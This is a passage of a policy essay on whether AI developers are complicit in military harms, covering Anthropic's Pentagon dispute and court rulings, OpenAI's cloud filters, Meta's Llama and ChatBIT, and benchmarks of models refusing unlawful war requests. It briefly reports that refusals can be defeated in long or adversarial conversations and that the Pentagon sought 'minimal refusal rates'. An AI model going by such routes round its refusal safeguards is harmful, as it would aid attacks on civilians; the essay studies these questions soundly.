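If Anthropic's account is right, its power over any version of Claude ended when the Pentagon deployed it. But Anthropic had an interest in looking powerless, because the government was accusing it of being able to tamper with its tools in wartime. The Wall Street Journal reported that officers asked Claude for advice on targeting hours after President Trump blacklisted the company (Salvaggio (2026), in *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment*). Anthropic did control the design of its models, and had used that control for these customers in particular. In a statement about its dispute with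 the Pentagon, it said it was the first leading AI company to provide custom models for national security.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a different arrangement. The company's models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI runs the safety filters itself and can update the programs that flag forbidden requests. It says this lets it verify independently that the military stays within agreed limits. Staff with security clearances also remain involved.

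If this works as described, OpenAI can control particular uses of its model in a way that Anthropic could not. OpenAI could also hardly claim that it had no means of noticing a pattern in an army's requests, since it filters them. But a filter can check only the information it receives, so it may catch a request to fly an armed drone without a human operator, yet be unable to detect that the "barracks" in another request is a school.

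### Can a developer be complicit without control?

It seems unfair to blame people for something they could not affect. The Hamburg court used roughly this reasoning to acquit a technician who worked for the firm that sold Zyklon B but had no influence over the deliveries. Similarly, if thieves steal a well-guarded model and sell it to an army, the developer has not chosen to help the army, even though the army benefits from the developer's work.

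An arms dealer who sells rifles to a militia, knowing that it will shoot villagers with them, has no control over the rifles after the sale. Few people would accept that as an excuse, because the dealer could have refused to sell them.

Complicity seems to require control over one's own contribution, but not over what the principal, such as an army, does with it. A supplier that could direct the army's attacks would be closer to a commander than to an accomplice. If losing control after delivery were enough to excuse a developer, it could escape responsibility for almost anything by delivering a copy of its model and then ending contact with the customer.

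A developer's control over its model affects how much blame it deserves, and when. Imagine that two developers supply the same army in good faith. One hosts its model, and the other installs a copy on the army's computers and provides nothing further. A year later, reliable evidence shows that the army is using both models to plan massacres. Neither developer is to blame for what it reasonably believed at the start. But if the host keeps answering the army's requests, it helps with every later massacre, while the other developer is no longer providing any help that it could withdraw.

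Developers can be blamed for the decision to give up control, so they don't necessarily avoid blame by doing so early. A developer that knows the army's record and hands over a copy of its model merely to avoid awkward questions gives up its best means of stopping a foreseeable crime. The army may have good reasons for wanting its own copy, such as needing software that works when the network is down or that no foreigner can switch off. The developer can reasonably accept less control for these reasons, but it should then be more careful about whom it supplies.

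### Meta's Llama and the Chinese military

An open-weight developer gives up control over access, use and supply all at once. The best-known military example is ChatBIT, which Pomfret and Pang reported for Reuters in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). In a paper that June, six Chinese researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, described fine-tuning a Llama model on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted it to process intelligence and answer questions for operational decisions, and proposed to extend it later to strategic planning and command.

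Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called any use by the Chinese military "unauthorized". But Meta had limited means of enforcing those terms because anyone could download the model. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, makes the same point about open models in general. Besides ChatBIT, Pomfret and Pang found a paper by two researchers at a Chinese state aircraft company who had used Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming in electronic warfare.

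There is little evidence that ChatBIT was useful. The ChatBIT paper did not specify whether anyone had put the model into service, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists it as demonstrated rather than deployed. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that so few records could achieve much, but this is a weak reason for doubt because fine-tuning needs far less data than training a model from scratch. A better reason to hesitate before calling Meta complicit is that nobody has connected ChatBIT to any attack, lawful or unlawful.

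Reports disagree about which model the researchers used to build ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B but give its release date as February 2023, which is when Meta released the original Llama. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* names Llama-13B. The difference affects how much control Meta gave up voluntarily. Meta tried to limit the original Llama to researchers it approved, but someone leaked it online about a week later. Meta then chose to make Llama 2 available to almost anyone.

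How much must a developer foresee before it is at fault for releasing an open-weight model? Some army will almost certainly download any capable one. If foreseeing that were enough for fault, every open release would be wrong, and perhaps publishing a good chemistry textbook would be too. But if the developer had to know which army would commit which crime, almost no open release would be wrong, because a developer that doesn't choose who uses its model almost never knows this.

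It seems more reasonable to weigh what the model would add to the abilities of the armies most likely to misuse it against its value to everyone else. A general chatbot from 2023 probably added little to the abilities of a state with its own AI laboratories, and it had many harmless uses. A model that recognises individuals in drone footage and predicts where they sleep would greatly increase some armies' ability to kill unlawfully. Releasing it to everyone would be reckless even if the developer could not name an army that wanted it.

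Simmons-Edler and colleagues observe that AI researchers often don't know that their work may shape combat. Meta could not claim this after November 2024, when it learned that Chinese military researchers were interested in its models. It released the open-weight Llama 4 the following April. Knowing of this interest was far from knowing that it was assisting a crime, but it gave Meta a reason to fine-tune each new model for targeting, as an army might, and measure the result before release. Meta could also have offered each model through its own interface for some months before releasing the weights, to see what people tried to do with it.

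### Do models refuse unlawful requests?

Training a model to refuse unlawful requests is attractive because the training stays with the model, even on networks the developer can't see. Researchers' tests of how well this works have had mixed results.

Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight models 322 requests that openly sought help breaking humanitarian law, such as by disguising fighters as civilians. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all of them, GPT-4o 98.8 per cent, Llama 3.3 93.2 per cent and Mistral Large 88.8 per cent. The models differed much more in how often they explained their refusals. OpenAI's o3-mini gave a reason on only 8 per cent of the requests, against 80 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mavi and colleagues favour explicit explanations partly because stock refusals are easier to get around. When they added a standing instruction about humanitarian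 and human rights law, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of explained refusals rose from 25 to 98 per cent. An army that controls its own copy of a model could add or remove such an instruction.

These were blunt requests with no follow-up. One was for a drone program that would find hospitals and launch missiles at them, and some models objected but still wrote part of the code. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) calls the refusals encouraging but "fragile", because they may not hold up in long conversations, against deliberate attempts to defeat them, or when the model acts with little supervision.

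*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested longer interactions by running GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 through 30 simulated crises each. In every crisis, one model controlled six imaginary countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country each turn from a list of 30. Five of the listed actions were strikes on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Llama chose at least one such strike in 67 per cent of its crises, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in 17 per cent. The average expected death toll of a strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

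These figures are less alarming when compared with random choice, which would produce about 42 civilian strikes per crisis. Each crisis involves 252 choices, because six countries each take three actions on each of 14 turns. Llama averaged 3.5 civilian strikes, GPT-4o 1.5 and Gemini 0.9. The models mostly avoided civilian targets, but not reliably enough for anyone to trust them unsupervised. Drinkall acknowledges that the list of available actions, half of which were strikes, may have encouraged aggression, and there were no human players for comparison.

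Two newer tests come from 2026. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, asked nine models for plans in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 respected the relevant legal limits 92 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85 per cent, while three small models managed between 31 and 39 per cent. Compressing the small models to run on weaker hardware made them worse still, and Llama 3.2 3B fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent. With an open-weight model, the user makes that change, and the developer can't prevent it. (Two of the three models that judged the answers, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were also the two top scorers, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

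In Li and colleagues' tests, the small models refused least and also obeyed the law least. This doesn't support their conclusion that how often a model refuses is "completely decoupled" from how well it obeys the law. Their results better support their argument that refusals can be arbitrary. The three commercial models all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused comparable ones from the former Soviet Union.

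*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American military law and ethics, and counted refusals as failures. Average scores ranged from 81 to 95 per cent. Counting refusals this way makes sense for these questions, since an officer who asks how to treat prisoners lawfully should get an answer. But a model can choose the right rule on a test and still propose a strike that breaks it.

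None of these tests shows how the versions that armies use behave. Those versions may have been trained differently, they receive real intelligence, and people may or may not check their answers. It is also rarely obvious that a real request is unlawful. For example, an officer might ask for a summary of an old file on a military compound where a school now stands. The request is proper, so even a model that refused every unlawful request in testing would answer it, and its refusal training would not protect the children.

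The results still matter to a developer's fault, because the developer can learn from them which failures to warn an army about. Design will matter more as armies adopt agents, models that carry out many steps by themselves. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that agents take over initiative and interpretation, including deciding when to ask a human. ICRC's *Collaboration without over reliance* (2026) warns states not to expect too much of design, or of companies' grasp of the Geneva Conventions, because states have the duty to obey the law. That is right, but a state's duty to check a target doesn't excuse a developer that built an agent to skip the check.

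### When must a developer stop helping?

A developer that hosts a model continues to help its users for as long as it leaves the service on, because its computers answer each new request. It therefore cannot excuse leaving the service on by calling this an omission and arguing that failing to prevent someone else's crime is usually less serious than assisting it. Updating a delivered copy, sending engineers to repair it or renewing the contract is also continued help. A developer with strong evidence that this help contributes to unlawful attacks should stop providing it, for the same reason that it should not have started if it had known. It need not withdraw everything if, like Microsoft in Israel, it can separate the services involved from the rest.

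The duty is harder to justify when the developer no longer provides anything. Suppose it discovers that it can still use an old maintenance link to disable a copy of its model that an army is using to bomb villages. Doing so would be preventing a harm rather than ceasing to help. The developer probably still has some duty to act, because it made the tool and may be the only one able to disable it. But secretly switching off military software could kill people whom the software protects from missiles, and would confirm armies' fears about buying from foreign companies. Giving the army notice and disabling only the targeting function would be much easier to defend, provided the delay did not allow more massacres.

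The developer of an open-weight model has no such link. It can still refuse to help the army adapt the model, and consider the army's conduct before publishing a more capable version. If it discovers a dangerous defect, such as a tendency to present old records as current, it can publish a warning. It can't make anyone read the warning, but an army has a reason to read it if it wants to avoid hitting the wrong building.

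## How do usage policies affect a developer's culpability?

A developer with no technical control over its model can still write rules for the people who use it. These usage policies are easy to write and change. The same policy can be good evidence that a company acted in good faith, as companies argue, and that it foresaw the harm, as critics argue.

### How the military terms changed

In June 2018, after its employees protested against Project Maven, Google published a list of AI applications that it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, though its principles still refer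 to international law and human rights. Even the old ban was narrower than it looks, because a program that summarises intercepted phone calls doesn't have injury as its principal purpose, though an army may use the summaries to choose whom to bomb.

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The revised version dropped the second phrase but kept a ban on using the service to "develop or use weapons". Since October 2025, the policy has also required OpenAI's approval for national security work. OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon lets it use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", with limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, but Pentagon policy doesn't always require it.

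The Intercept (2026) obtained a contract document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording in an early draft, and the Pentagon says no current contract contains it. But according to 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI* (2026), a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. Such a clause could have a benign purpose, since a civilian model may refuse an army medic's questions about blast wounds. Complying would still mean weakening a safeguard that works even when no one is monitoring how the model is used.

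Meta's July 2023 usage policy for Llama 2 banned "military, warfare" and espionage uses. On 4 November 2024, days after the news about ChatBIT, Meta announced an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. It later extended the exception to several allied countries, NATO and EU institutions. Whether Meta permits a military use of Llama therefore now depends more on the user than on the purpose.

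Anthropic's general policy bans using Claude to design or produce weapons. In June 2024, it announced that selected government agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but it kept its bans on the use of weapons, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. It later relaxed these bans considerably. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, by January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's platform partners permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Neither ban would have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, even if Claude had helped to plan it, because people approved the target and the surveillance ban covered only Americans.

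The table gives the terms as publicly known in late 2026.

| | General terms | Terms for the American military |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Principles no longer rule out weapons | Supplies classified networks, but its full contract is not public |
| OpenAI | No developing or using weapons; national security work needs approval | "All lawful purposes", with limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance |
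| Meta | No military use of Llama | Permitted by exception, as it is for some allies |
| Anthropic | No designing or producing weapons | Excluded from Pentagon systems; its last terms banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |

### Who decides what is lawful?

Suppose officers ask a model to rank apartment blocks by how many enemy fighters live in each. A developer that bans only unlawful use can't call this a breach of its policy without knowing how many civilians live there and what military advantage the officers expect. A developer that bans target ranking can call it a breach immediately. A developer that permits "all lawful purposes" may have to let the model answer unless someone can show that the attack would be illegal.

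A ban on unlawful use and a permission for all lawful use have different effects when the parties disagree about what is lawful, even though both allow whatever the law allows. A developer that bans unlawful use and has a contractual right to suspend service can do so before the dispute is settled, whereas one that has promised to support every lawful purpose may break the contract by stopping.

Banning a category of use avoids arguments about the law, but it also forbids some lawful uses that could save lives. A ban on ranking targets would stop a careful staff from using AI to find the target with the fewest civilians nearby. People can also argue about where the category ends. If an officer approves a list of 50 targets in a minute, lawyers may disagree about whether that is human control or autonomous warfare.

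Unless the contract names someone else, the customer's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, and courts rarely review their decisions on military operations. The White House and the United Nations mission, for example, disagreed about whether all the strikes on Iran were lawful. If "lawful" means whatever the customer's lawyers approve, the term gives the developer almost no protection against taking part in a crime. A better contract would explicitly refer to international humanitarian law and let independent lawyers with security clearances settle disputes. But no contract can bind a war crimes prosecutor, and an executive who knows that an attack is a massacre is still culpable after accepting a legal memo that calls it something else.

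Lawful uses can also be harmful. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that in February the Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". Anthropic was worried partly about surveillance that is legal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency that may lawfully buy phone location data could use a model to work out where millions of people worship or see a doctor.

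### What a policy can prove

If a developer bans the use of its model to choose people for attack and an army uses it that way anyway, the ban may still reduce the harm, because armies have lawyers who read contracts and some officers will obey a term they could break in secret. The Pentagon fought hard to remove Anthropic's restrictions, which suggests it thought they mattered, though it may only have objected to them on principle. But Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, as Amodei acknowledged after the strikes on Iran, and the California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions. If a developer can monitor use, even through auditors with security clearances, and cuts off units that break its terms, it will probably prevent some attacks. Its policy then lowers its blame by reducing what its model contributes to the harm.

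A ban is also evidence about purpose, since executives who wanted an army to murder civilians would have little reason to forbid it, except as cover. A sincere ban could decide the case under the Rome Statute's purpose standard. It helps much less under the knowledge standard, because executives can forbid something and still know that their customer is doing it. The ban looks sincere if the developer investigates a breach promptly and suspends the responsible unit's access. If the developer learns of a breach and renews the contract unchanged, a prosecutor could cite the ban to show that the executives knew the use was unacceptable and helped anyway.

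A usage policy can prove that the developer foresaw a harm, because a developer has to think of a use before banning it. In emails to the Pentagon, Amodei explained that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. If staff had used it that way and killed civilians, the victims' lawyers would have quoted the emails to show that Anthropic expected such failures, and Anthropic would have quoted them to show that it had warned the Pentagon. The Intercept reports that the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four developers also required them to forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, doubts that the companies are as good at forecasting as the contracts claim. But a company that has agreed to forecast risks will find it harder to say that it never thought of misuse.

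Banning a misuse in a usage policy can be evidence that the developer foresaw it, but foresight should count against a developer only if it did too little about what it foresaw. If judges treated every ban as an admission of guilt, lawyers would tell developers not to write any. A developer that foresaw a misuse, banned it and looked for it has behaved better than one that never considered the possibility. Monitoring carries a legal risk, because a developer that finds a breach knows about it and has a duty to respond, but that is not a good reason to stop monitoring.

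Finally, a policy can mislead people. Employees may stay at a company, and legislators may leave a gap in the law, because they believe a published ban works. A developer would deceive them if it advertised a ban on targeting while its engineers adapted the model for targeting under a private exception. It could largely avoid misleading people by publishing the exceptions, the number of breaches found and its response to each. A developer that can't monitor a customer at all should admit that its ban relies on the customer's promise to comply.

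In an internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement "safety theater". Anthropic's own restrictions can be judged by the same standard. They were stricter on paper because they prohibited some uses that the law allowed. But they depended on the Pentagon keeping a promise, whereas OpenAI says it runs its own filters. If OpenAI's account is accurate, its terms were easier to enforce even though they prohibited less.

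### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO (2025)). The companies were to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" (Biddle (2026)). Possible uses ran from logistics to "warfighting". The Pentagon had already granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the restrictions on Claude were in force.

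The dispute began that autumn, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept these terms.

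On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept it. Otherwise, he said, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

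Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designations followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei and told him they were "very close".

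Michael's memo gave several reasons. He argued that limits stricter than the law gave Anthropic a veto over military operations, and that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also objected to the company's statements in the press and to an executive's question about one operation. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had secret access to the models it had delivered.

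Michael's more serious complaint was that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. This was a weak point in Anthropic's position, because officers under attack can't wait for a software company to answer the phone. Michael described the suggestion as a demand for a role in approving operations. The judge in California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage limits.

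On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection AI (Financial Radars, *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms*, 2026). Given Hegseth's order, the companies presumably accepted "any lawful use" in some form. Michael told Vincent that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Claude by September, and that the work on Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

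### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. Judge Rita Lin decided the San Francisco case on 27 August 2026. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided the other case by two votes to one on 25 September.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence procurement | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
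| Was Claude a risk under that law? | No, the law concerns covert sabotage by an adversary | Yes, the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon acted over a contract term it thought essential |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic got no chance to respond beforehand | Anthropic got prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |
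| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

Lin also ruled against Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that a restricted model might fail during an operation. Reuters quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which she presumably thought Anthropic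 did not meet.

The courts were applying different laws, so they could disagree about the risk without contradicting each other. It is harder to see how both can be right about motive, since Hegseth made the two designations on the same day. Lin had considerable evidence of retaliation, including Hegseth's public attack on Anthropic's "arrogance". The Washington majority was right that an army has reason to worry about a model that refuses requests. That worry would justify changing suppliers, but it doesn't obviously justify labeling the old one a security risk. The Pentagon replied that an ordinary change of supplier would not keep Claude out of its contractors' products.

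On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The government had also appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit's ruling. No appeal against her August judgment has been reported.

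Neither court decided whether Anthropic was complicit in anything. The judges considered whether the government could penalise a supplier for its terms and public statements, not whether Claude had contributed to an unlawful strike. Anthropic's win in California and loss in Washington are therefore no evidence about whether its restrictions were adequate or whether selling without them is innocent.

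### Should governments or suppliers set the limits?

Unlike a government that fights badly, the head of a software company can't be voted out. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, so a single executive had a great deal of power over whether the attack could go ahead. Governments also have intelligence that suppliers never see, and may know that an enemy's weapons leave no time for a person to approve each response. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses, the military is left uncertain about what it can do, but accepts that a company may decline the government's business.

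Suppliers have a good case too. Nobody has a duty to sell a product for a use just because that use is lawful. Pfizer won't supply its drugs for executions, even though some American states lawfully execute people, and nobody thinks its refusal usurps their legislatures' authority. Some limits also rest on technical knowledge. A crane maker can set a maximum load without claiming to know more about construction than the builder, and Amodei said something similar about Claude and autonomous weapons. An election also can't authorise a government to unlawfully kill foreign civilians, who had no vote in it.

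These arguments conflict less than they seem to. A government should decide which operations its forces carry out, and a supplier should decide in advance what it is willing to sell. If the limits are general and the army knows them before it signs, it can look for another supplier. Approving missions one at a time is much closer to the veto that Hegseth objected to, so a supplier should avoid this unless it has strong evidence that it is helping with serious crimes.

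A supplier's freedom to set terms is harder to defend if no other company can replace that supplier. Michael said the Pentagon's dependence on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute. The Pentagon now has several suppliers, so one company's refusal is unlikely to stop an operation. If every capable developer refused the same lawful and urgent use, the case for Congress to intervene would be stronger. Unlike Hegseth, who set his terms in a memo, Congress would at least have to debate the intervention in public.

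### Does government pressure excuse a supplier?

Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the dispute. Other developers could see this when they negotiated their own terms, so a company that accepted "all lawful purposes" may have done so partly out of fear.

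Under the Rome Statute, duress requires a threat of death or serious bodily harm, so lost revenue would not excuse an executive who knowingly helped with a war crime. Moral blame can vary more gradually. In the earlier scoring example, if a threat halved the voluntariness of the military contractor's contribution, its blameworthiness would fall from 2.4 to 1.2, still above the open-weight developer's 0.8. How far a threat should lower the score depends on what the developer would have lost by refusing and how bad the wrong was. Fear of bankruptcy might largely excuse a small company that drops a ban on routine intelligence work, but it would do little to excuse a company that knowingly helps officers find families to bomb.

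Legal compulsion is a better excuse than commercial pressure. If the government had used the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to hand over Claude without restrictions, most of the blame for that help would have shifted to the officials who gave the order. Anthropic would still have been obliged to limit its help to what the order required, and to challenge the order if it reasonably could. A company that offers its customer extra improvements can't claim that anyone forced it to make them, just as Friedrich Flick couldn't claim he was forced to do the extra work he sought from the Nazi regime.

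Pressure also can't excuse what a supplier did before anyone threatened it. Anthropic began supplying the Pentagon willingly and wanted to continue with two restrictions. The threats came only days before the Iran war, so they would be a poor excuse if Claude contributed to an unlawful strike on the first day. Threats matter more for the months that followed, when Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. But Amodei had already offered to help with a transition, so it isn't clear that the threat changed what Anthropic did.

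Suppliers can make officials' threats less effective by supporting one another. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their employers, however, signed contracts with the Pentagon. A company that gives in because it fears the same treatment has some excuse, but one that mainly wants to win the punished rival's business has almost none. If the Washington ruling stands, the threat will be more credible to the next developer that wants to refuse. That developer would deserve somewhat less blame for giving in, and the officials who threatened it would deserve more.
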